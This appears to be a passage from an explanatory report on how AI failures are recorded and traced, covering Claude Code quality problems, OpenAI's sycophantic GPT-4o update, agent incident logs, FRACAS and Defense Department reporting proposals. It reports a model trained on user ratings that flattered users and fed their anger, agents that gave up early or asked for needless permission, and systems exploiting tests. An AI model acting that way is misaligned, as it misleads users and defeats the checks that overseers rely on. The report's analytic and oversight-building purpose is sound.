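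Complaints jumped on 29 August, the day of the routing change. The company knew about both but did not immediately connect them, and it had no clear way to match complaints to recent changes. Some teams in the focus groups on monitoring had the same problem.

Anthropic also switched to an exact but slightly slower method for finding the most probable tokens, and it now checks new releases for unexpected characters. It designed tests that distinguish working from broken versions more reliably. Outsiders can't check most of this account because they don't have the server logs.

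### When users' ratings helped cause the failure

In August 2025, users correctly reported a problem that the tests had missed. OpenAI had a different problem that April, when it released a bad update partly because users had rated it well.

OpenAI finished releasing a new version of GPT-4o, the main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. According to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

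OpenAI trains such updates partly by *reinforcement learning*. The model writes several answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to like answers that agree with them.

An extra signal can reverse which answer training favours. For example, the original signal might score an honest answer about a bad business plan 0.9 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings would score them 0.4 and 0.8. Training on the original signal alone favours honesty. If each signal counts for half, the honest answer scores 0.65 and the flattering one 0.70, so training favours flattery. OpenAI has not published its weights, but it believes the combined changes weakened the main signal, which had been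 limiting sycophancy.

Before the release, OpenAI compared the old and new versions on a small number of users, who seemed to like the new one. The comparison measured thumbs ratings, users' preferences and how much they used the product. Thumbs ratings had also been used in training, so the comparison wasn't an independent check. If flattery raises ratings during training, it will also raise them in the test. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and trusted the users' reactions, which it later called the wrong decision.

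Ranking problems by number of thumbs-down ratings, as Microsoft ranked crashes, would not have helped either, because a user who enjoys the flattery presses thumbs-up and the failure is counted as a success. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter review from a few days earlier, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and says OpenAI will give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction takes longer to measure, so this change would increase label delay.

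The update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have caused the problem. It did not say how much each contributed. It could find out by training more versions, each without one of the changes, but every version would need its own training run.

The company said it would test for sycophancy before each release and let behaviour problems block a release even when the ratings are good. It also said it would offer some updates first to volunteers who want to give direct feedback.

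### Claude Code in the spring of 2026

Users of Claude Code began to complain again in early March 2026. In late April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributed their complaints to three changes in the software around the model. The models and the API were unaffected.

On 4 March the company had lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks before it acts, from high to medium. At high effort, some users had waited so long that the program seemed frozen. The company's tests showed slightly worse results at medium effort but much shorter waits. Users said that Claude Code felt less intelligent, and the company restored the old setting on 7 April. Whether this was a failure is debatable, since the software worked as designed and anyone could raise the effort. But most users kept the default even after the program began to show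 the setting more prominently.

The second change contained an ordinary bug. Claude Code keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the reasons for each edit remain available to the model. From 26 March, the program was supposed to delete old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour away, to save money and time. Instead, it kept deleting reasoning at every later step. The model continued working with less and less of the reasoning behind its actions, and it repeated itself or chose strange tools.

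The same bug probably also made people reach their usage limits too quickly, because the shortened conversations no longer matched the stored copies that make repeated requests cheaper. A company that sorted complaints by symptom would have filed reports of forgetfulness separately from reports of high usage.

Engineers had trouble reproducing the bug because it affected only conversations that had been idle for an hour. An unrelated internal experiment also interfered, and a change in how the program displayed reasoning suppressed the bug in most of their test sessions. They took more than a week to find the cause and fixed the bug on 10 April.

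The third change was an instruction to keep text between actions to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless the task needed more. After finding no harm in weeks of internal testing, Anthropic released it on 16 April. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the model's instructions to measure the effect of each (*ablation*) and ran a broader set of tests. On one test, the instruction lowered performance by 3%. Anthropic removed it on 20 April.

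The earlier tests had evidently used tasks on which the line did little harm.

### A customer's own analysis

Some customers keep records detailed enough to investigate failures themselves. Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chip maker AMD, published an analysis of more than 6,800 Claude Code sessions containing nearly 235,000 tool calls. TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks* reports that cases of the agent giving up early, dodging responsibility or asking for unnecessary permission rose from none in early March to about ten a day.

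The timing fits the lower effort setting of 4 March. But Laurenzo dated the decline to around February, before any of the three changes that Anthropic later identified. The figure of ten a day is also hard to interpret without knowing how many sessions her team ran each day before and after.

Anthropic had changed what customers could see, which complicated her analysis. In *Issue*, a Hacker News thread about the analysis, a member of the Claude Code team replied that a February update hid the model's reasoning from the screen without affecting the reasoning itself. Anyone who judged how hard the model was thinking by how much reasoning appeared in their records would have seen a sudden drop, even if the model thought as much as before. That drop would be a data pipeline fault in the customer's measurements, and it could not explain why the agent gave up more often.

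Some users were dissatisfied with the review. They told Fortune (2026) and wrote online that the company had dismissed their complaints for weeks, and at least one doubted that it had found all the problems.

The improvements Anthropic promised in 2025 mainly concerned its servers. In 2026 the servers worked properly, and the faults were in the program that decides what input the model receives and how long it reasons. The company now plans to release changes to this program gradually, test every change to the instructions more broadly, and have its own staff use the public version of Claude Code more.

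### What an agent's record should contain

An agent such as Claude Code takes dozens of steps, and its last message may be little help in finding where it went wrong. In a 2025 paper on incident analysis for AI agents, Carson Ezell, Xavier Roberts-Gaal and Alan Chan sort possible causes into three groups: the system itself, its context (such as misleading text on a web page), and the agent's handling of the task (such as misunderstanding a request). They want investigators to have access to activity logs, documentation of the system, and information about its tools.

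Suppose an office agent orders 50 boxes of paper when its user asked for five. The record should make it possible to check at least these causes:

| Part of the record | What it should hold | Possible cause of the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version and settings, including reasoning effort | A new version makes more mistakes with quantities |
| Prompt | Everything the user and the operator told the agent | A new instruction to be brief led it to skip a confirmation |
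| Tools | Each tool's version, what the agent sent and what came back | An updated ordering tool converts boxes into packs, ten to a box, but the supplier counts boxes |
| Memory | What the agent could see of earlier steps and sessions | The number five had dropped out, and an old order for 50 remained |
| Permissions | What the agent could do without approval | Someone had removed the limit on large orders |
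| Outside changes | Dated changes to websites, data and connected services | The tool always sent packs, and the supplier has just begun to count boxes |

In both the tool example and the last one, the supplier receives the number 50 and delivers 50 boxes. Only the dates of the changes show whether the tool or the supplier changed. The missing limit is a different kind of cause, since it allowed the order to go through but didn't produce the wrong number.

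With such a record, an engineer can rerun the task with one part changed, using stored replies in place of the real supplier. One rerun proves little because the model's choices vary. If the agent gets the quantity wrong in two of 20 runs with the old instructions and six of 20 with the new ones, the difference could easily be due to chance. A difference between 20 and 60 errors in 200 runs each is unlikely to be due to chance.

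Storing everything would be expensive and intrusive. An operator could borrow Microsoft's approach and keep a short record of every session, including versions and settings. It would keep full records only for failures and for a random sample of the other sessions, as a comparison group. Rao and colleagues add that parts of a record are often on different machines, and engineers struggle to assemble them.

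### Sorting failures in session records

An operator with thousands of sessions needs a way to group similar failures, like Microsoft's buckets for crash reports. Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, tried this on an agent that checks company accounts. They ran it 220 times on invented documents, some with planted errors, and compared results within each run, between runs, and across the system's structure.

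How much a problem varied across runs helped to characterise it. One fault in the connections between the system's parts appeared identically in every run, as a built-in defect should, while problems visible only by comparing runs varied widely. The researchers could not tell runs with planted errors from clean ones because the system's built-in defects hid the difference. An operator with an immature agent may therefore have to repair the connections between its parts before error counts are useful.

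Fixed rules then sent 243 findings to people for investigation and 10,210 to automatic tracking. This would save a great deal of work, but the same rules defined what counted as serious, so the split doesn't show that the 10,210 were harmless. The lead author works for a company in this field, and the study used no data from real customers.

Operators also want to know how many kinds of failure they have yet to see. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, build on a method that biologists use to estimate how likely the next animal they meet is to belong to a new species. In its basic form, the Good-Turing estimate, this probability is roughly

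number of types seen exactly once / number of observations

If 1,000 sessions contain nine types of failure, four of which occurred only once, the chance that a new type will appear in the next session is about 0.4%. The types seen once help estimate the chance of finding an unseen type because the developer nearly missed them too.

A developer who recalculates this after every session and stops testing when the number looks good will tend to stop when it looks good partly by chance. Li and colleagues therefore calculate an upper limit that remains valid however often the developer checks it. On records of real coding-agent sessions, their limit was tighter than one calculated by correcting the simple estimate for repeated checking.

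The result depends on what counts as a new type. If the developer counts "deleted a test database" and "deleted a customer's records" as one type, the estimate will probably be lower, though the agent is no safer. The guarantee applies only to the system that the developer tested, so Anthropic's one-line instruction of 16 April would have been a reason to restart the count.

### The gaps between developers and deployers

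Several companies usually share responsibility for an AI product, and each holds part of the record. Rao and colleagues, writing for NIST in March 2026, studied why so little of that record passes between them. They reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops in April and May 2025, the first with 33 federal employees, another with 26 outside experts and another with 157 people. Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements by subject and by whether they described a gap, an obstacle or an open question.

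The method is good for finding out which problems practitioners have, but not for measuring how common the problems are. NIST invited people who already worked on monitoring, took notes instead of recording the discussions, and tested none of the claims. The report also gives total attendance as over 250, although the three figures add up to 216.

Participants wanted guidance on which incidents to report and to whom. Some did not know whether to report a model's bad behaviour to the same place as a security flaw. The report also questions whether a record of separate incidents can capture harm that affects thousands of people slightly and may be invisible in any one case. Mild flattery of millions of ChatGPT users would be an example.

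Companies share information poorly with their suppliers and customers. Participants asked which measurements a company should send to each, and under what circumstances. Activity logs may contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent, and contracts with business customers may forbid sharing the logs. Companies also gain little from reporting their own failures and treat much of the relevant information as trade secrets.

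In August 2025, some of Amazon's requests to Sonnet 4 went to the wrong server, about one in 550 at the worst point. A firm running a customer-service program on the model through Amazon could have looked up which of its customers received odd answers, but it could not see the routing. Anthropic could see the routing, but its engineers had limited access to the conversations. To link bad answers to misrouted requests, the firm would have had to send Anthropic the time and an identifying number for each bad answer, and Anthropic would have had to check which server had produced it.

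## Applying military failure reporting to AI, 2021 to 2026

When several companies each hold part of the record of a failure, they need an agreed procedure for combining the parts. Some reliability engineers think the military already has such a procedure, called FRACAS. Statisticians at Virginia Tech argued in 2021 for applying reliability methods to AI. One of them, Yili Hong, also co-wrote a 2026 paper that proposes using FRACAS for AI systems.

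### The SMART framework

The 2021 framework of Hong and colleagues is called SMART, after five tasks:

- *Structure*: list the system's hardware and software, and work out how they affect each other and respond to their surroundings.
- *Metrics*: choose what to count as a failure and what to divide the count by.
- *Analysis of failure causes*: find out how the system fails and which factors make failure more likely.
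- *Reliability assessment*: fit a statistical model to the failures and use it to estimate and predict.
- *Test planning*: decide which data to collect, and how to provoke rare failures sooner.

Engineers can provoke failures sooner. They could have the delivery robots make more deliveries a day, feed the detector damaged pictures, or send the robots out in bad weather.

Hong and colleagues group the causes of AI failures under the operating environment, the data and the model, and stress that these interact. They reviewed the 126 incidents then in the AI Incident Database and linked 72 to reliability. Deaths or injuries occurred in 29 of the 72, though journalists are more likely to report such cases.

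The framework could excuse too many failures because it treats an object absent from the training data as outside the intended operating environment. If a failure counts only under the stated conditions of use, a robot company could say its robot did not fail when it overlooked a new kind of rental scooter. To avoid this, the company should define those conditions by streets and weather rather than by training images.

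SMART covers the analysis of failures but doesn't specify who must fix a failure or when its case may be closed. Pan and colleagues use FRACAS to specify both.

### What the old terms mean for AI

A power supply fails when its voltage drops. Pan and colleagues count an AI agent as failing also when it does a job in an unacceptable way, such as opening a file without authorisation, even if the result is right. They count a generative model's correct answer as a failure if the reasoning behind it is unsound. A model that detects a gap in its evidence and refers the question to a person has worked properly.

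Both rules are sensible but hard to apply. The reasoning a model writes out may not be what produced its answer, as the paper warns, so a reviewer can't rely on it. If every referral counts as a success, a developer can lower the failure rate by making the model refer more questions, so the record should include the number of referrals.

Counting failures can also obscure the few that do most of the harm. Pan and colleagues estimate risk as the probability of a violation multiplied by its average severity. If 10,000 tasks produce 100 violations, of which 99 take up one hour of work each and one takes up 1,000 hours, the total is 1,099 hours, or about 0.11 hours per task. A fix that prevents 50 of the one-hour violations halves the count but lowers the risk by less than 5%.

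Exposure for an agent could be measured in hours of work, tasks or tool calls, and the choice can affect whether a new version appears more reliable. If an agent fails in 10 of 1,000 tasks and makes five tool calls per task, it has two failures per 1,000 calls. A new version that fails in just as many tasks but makes ten calls per task has only one failure per 1,000 calls, so it appears more reliable by that measure even though users would notice no difference.

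Repair can mean retraining the model, correcting its documents, adding a check before it acts or reducing its permissions. Unlike replacing a solder joint, reducing permissions removes some of the system's abilities. If an operator stopped an agent from ordering parts, the wrong orders would end and the fix would look perfect to anyone who measured only the failure rate, but the agent could no longer place correct orders either.

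Evidence of an AI system's reliability is no longer valid once its model, documents or tools change. Pan and colleagues want operators to set out each reliability claim in a written *reliability case* that also lists which changes require new evidence. They would apply the same rule to a system that modifies itself, treating every change it keeps as a repair with its own version number.

### One outdated procedure from report to close-out

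Pan and colleagues briefly mention a maintenance assistant that retrieves a superseded procedure. They don't develop the case, so the details here are invented. A language model presents the procedure as current, a technician follows it, and the repair goes wrong, although no single component seems to have failed.

Mechanics at a helicopter base put questions to the assistant. A search tool finds passages in a library of manuals, and the model writes an answer from them. On 15 June a mechanic asks how tightly to fasten a hydraulic pump. The assistant gives a figure from revision C of the procedure, which no longer applies to that pump, and the pump leaks during a test on the ground. By the time the base closes the case, the record reads:

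| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Failure | Assistant gave a figure from revision C as current; revision D has applied to this pump since 4 May |
| Conditions | Helicopter 27, fitted with the new type of pump |
| Configuration | Model 4.2, instructions version 11, search tool 2.3, library of 4 May |
| Time in use | Six weeks since the last change to the library |
| Exposure | 8,000 questions about procedures in those six weeks |
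| Consequence | Leak on the ground and six hours of rework; possible loss of hydraulic pressure in flight |
| Verification | Same error in 17 of 20 repeats |
| Related failures | 11 more in the logs, none of them reported |
| Cause | Update of 4 May added 41 revised procedures but left the old ones in place, with nothing to show when each applies |
| Contributing causes | No revision number in the answers; nobody responsible for old documents |
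| Interim action | Message to all mechanics on 15 June: check every revision number against the official list |
| Corrective action | Search picks the revision for the individual helicopter; every answer shows its revision number |
| Proof | Right revision for all 200 stored test questions; no recurrence in 2,000 questions in use |
| Status | Fix installed 29 June, report closed 10 July |

The engineer first copies the library and keeps access to the exact model version, since the next update could overwrite either. This preserves the evidence, as keeping the failed power supply did for the radar. Because a language model's answers vary, she asks the preserved system the same question 20 times, and it gives the old figure 17 times.

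She then changes one part at a time. A newer model with the same library makes the error 16 times out of 20. When she puts the original model back and removes revision C from the library, the error disappears, so the library is the likely source.

The logs record which revision each answer came from, so she can also find the failures nobody reported. Someone has to inspect those 11 repairs before the helicopters fly again.

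Pan and colleagues sort failures into four levels, and this failure involved three of them. The search tool returned the wrong document (a technical component), the assistant didn't check whether it was current (the operating loop), and nobody was responsible for old documents (governance). The fourth level, conduct, would have applied if the assistant had exceeded its authority, for example by signing off the repair itself. If the base corrected only the 41 procedures, the same failure could happen again after the next update.

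The engineers first try deleting all the old revisions. They test this on 200 stored questions that the assistant used to answer correctly, and it now gets six wrong because some helicopters still have the old pump, which requires revision C. The engineers instead have the assistant look up which pump a helicopter has before it chooses a revision, and it answers all 200 questions correctly.

Before the fix, the assistant made this error 12 times in 8,000 questions, or 1.5 times per 1,000. If the fix had done nothing, 2,000 further questions would have produced three errors on average. The chance of seeing none would have been about 5%, assuming the errors are independent.

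If the supplier had replaced the model on 5 July, some of this evidence would no longer have applied. The search tool's results would still have counted, because it chooses documents before the model sees them. The engineers would have had to check again that the model copied the figure and the revision number correctly.

### Objections to the analogy

Retraining can change every weight in a model, whereas replacing a solder joint leaves the rest of a radar unchanged. A retrained model may be closer to a new product than to a repaired one, in which case the old failure record is of little use in judging its reliability. Pan and colleagues recommend that engineers test each new version independently and compare its failures with those of the previous version. They cite a laboratory study in which researchers attacked an image classifier with altered pictures and retrained it. The classifier's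 accuracy could fall and then recover, and reliability growth models tracked the discovery of defects better when they accounted for the types of attack.

This answer works for common failures but not for rare ones. If a serious failure happens once in 100,000 tasks, an operator needs about 300,000 tasks without such a failure to show that a new version is better. An operator that handles 50,000 tasks a month and retrains monthly will never have enough tasks on any one version. It could pool the records of several versions, but only by assuming that they fail at similar rates, which is what it wanted to find out.

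Copies of a model also tend to fail together, whereas Lusser's law assumes that a radar's parts fail independently. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed at the same time, and they warn against multiplying the agents' reliabilities in such cases.

For example, the base might have two copies of a model check the assistant's answers. If each copy misses 5% of errors and the misses are independent, 0.25% of errors will get past both. If both copies miss the same errors, 5% will. An operator that hasn't measured the overlap knows only that the figure is between 0 and 5%.

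Pan and colleagues recommend measuring how often copies succeed together and, where that isn't possible, using limits of this kind. This solves the calculation problem, but independent evidence is still scarce. If 1,000 bases use the same model and library, one bad update can cause 1,000 failures in a day. Hardware has a milder form of this problem when a whole production batch is faulty.

A fix can also break something else, as deleting the old procedures did. The engineers accept that an update can damage earlier abilities, and that a higher test score may only mean that the system has learned to exploit the test. They want independent testing, and they want a person to approve important changes. But the base caught its mistake only because someone had stored questions about the old pump. Nobody can list everything that an assistant that takes any question used to get right, so the objection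 that a fix can cause new failures still partly holds.

The proposal also lacks field evidence. Pan and colleagues write that no repository yet records agents' failures in use together with their exposure and operating context. Most of the agent studies they cite are preprints that used simulated tasks or planted faults. They therefore give good reasons to run FRACAS on AI agents but don't show that it reduces failures. They advise limiting early use to tasks that a person confirms, such as looking up similar past failures, and blocking irreversible actions until the controls have proved effective in the field.

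### What the Defense Department requires after fielding

The Department of Defense's *DOD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets rules for testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems, and some of its duties continue after the forces begin to use a system:

| Who | Duty |
|---|---|
| Programme manager | Plan how to maintain the system, including what will trigger new tests and reports on its performance |
| Authors of the test strategy | Include a plan to detect changes in design or environment that may call for more testing |
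| Test organisations | Document unexpected outcomes in the operational environment |
| Test organisations | Support monitoring of the fielded system, such as automatic alerts and the ability to return to an earlier version |
| Test organisations | Make it possible to detect changes in the data in good time |

These duties cover detecting failures better than correcting them. The manual has no standard failure report, doesn't call for exposure data, and doesn't define when a failure may be closed. A programme could follow the manual and still leave the outdated procedures in the library.

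The manual also excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning until methods for testing them mature. The maintenance assistant runs on a language model, so these duties would not apply to it.

The Department's 2025 guidebooks on AI-enabled and autonomous systems are advisory, so programmes do not have to follow them. The National Academies' 2023 study of AI testing in the Air Force, also advisory, found that the service lacked a standard, repeatable testing process. The study favoured testing throughout a system's life.

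Congress has also required the Department to write a security and governance policy for all the AI it uses, including generative models, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The policy must address data poisoning, in which someone tampers with the data a model learns from, and jailbreaks, which bypass a model's restrictions. The Department must also set up a team to develop performance standards and testing procedures for models. The overview lists no duty to report incidents.

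### The repository and the proposed reporting programme

In 2023 the Pentagon said it was developing a repository of AI incidents. There is no clear public evidence that it was ever used. *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, stated in June 2026 that no federal programme comprehensively monitored AI incidents. A small or classified collection might exist nonetheless.

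In May 2026 a House subcommittee proposed a programme to report, track, analyse and remedy AI incidents and vulnerabilities in the Department of Defense. The programme is in Section 1501 of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, and would cover systems in development and testing as well as those in use.

An incident would include any event in which an AI system causes or could foreseeably cause unintended harm, operates outside its approved limits, or performs materially worse. This definition is much broader than the one in California's incident reporting law. The leaking pump would probably count, and a detector that slowly became less accurate might too. But the draft doesn't define "harm", and *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* found it unclear who would have to report.

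Under the draft, service members, civilian employees, contractors and subcontractors could make protected disclosures, and nobody who reports in good faith would face adverse contract action "on the basis of that report alone". Because of the word "alone", the Department could still end a contract over a detector that has become less accurate, even if it did not punish the contractor for reporting the problem. Pilots who report to NASA get more protection, since the FAA waives some penalties for the violation itself. The law firm expects some contractors to hesitate to share unfinished models.

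The programme had not become law by early December 2026. The committee approved the bill by 44 votes to 12 on 4 June, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the full House passed it on 22 July, with the programme still included, by 219 votes to 206. Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, gives the vote as 216 to 212.

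Senate Democrats had blocked debate on their chamber's version a week earlier, mainly over the war in Iran. On 3 December the majority leader said that negotiations were continuing (Richman, 2026, *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*). The final text may or may not keep the programme. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January, the new Congress, with Democrats controlling both chambers, will have to start again.

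### Secrecy, data rights and adversaries

Secrecy makes it harder to connect failures that have the same cause. If six classified programmes use the same version of a model and each has one odd failure, each may treat it as a one-off, though six such failures would justify an investigation. The proposed reporting programme would have procedures for protecting classified reports. It could remove the mission and place from each report and share only the version, type of failure and exposure, but investigators would then lack the details they need to find environmental causes. A shared list of unfixed weaknesses would also help an enemy who obtained it.

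Contracts can also prevent engineers from tracing a failure. To trace the pump error, the engineer needed the library, the logs and the exact model, and the base might own none of them. The Department of Defense makes programme managers responsible for obtaining the data, models and rights that testers need to evaluate performance. That duty doesn't bind a contractor who never agreed to provide them, so the department's manual also calls for testers to help shape the contracts.

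Both chambers' defense bills for 2027 would strengthen the government's position by making *government purpose rights* the default, according to Field (2026) in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*. These rights generally let the government use technical data for its own work and share them with other contractors for that purpose. The Senate's version is narrower and doesn't address how the rights would extend to subcontractors, one of which might supply the language model. Both bills also include "right to repair" provisions that would make it easier for the armed forces to fix their own equipment. The chairman of the House Armed Services Committee has doubted that major reforms of this kind will survive, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*.

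Adversaries create a different problem, because they can change the environment in response to a fix. A detector might miss only 5% of vehicles in exercises, but an enemy who discovers that a certain net hides vehicles from it will put that net on as many as he can. If the developer retrains the detector to recognise the net, the enemy can try another. Reliability growth curves are based on the assumption that fixing a fault removes a source of failure, but here each fix gives the enemy a reason to look for a new one. A long run without failures is also weak evidence of reliability, because the enemy may be saving what he knows for a war.

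The manual therefore requires survivability testing to include data poisoning and attempts to deceive the system or extract information from it. Testers can try only the attacks they think of, so the operational record still matters and should make it possible to tell an attack from an accident. If someone planted a false revision E in the helicopter library, the first symptom could be another leaking pump. The engineer could find the document by repeating the question, but would need a record of who added it and when to establish that it was sabotage.
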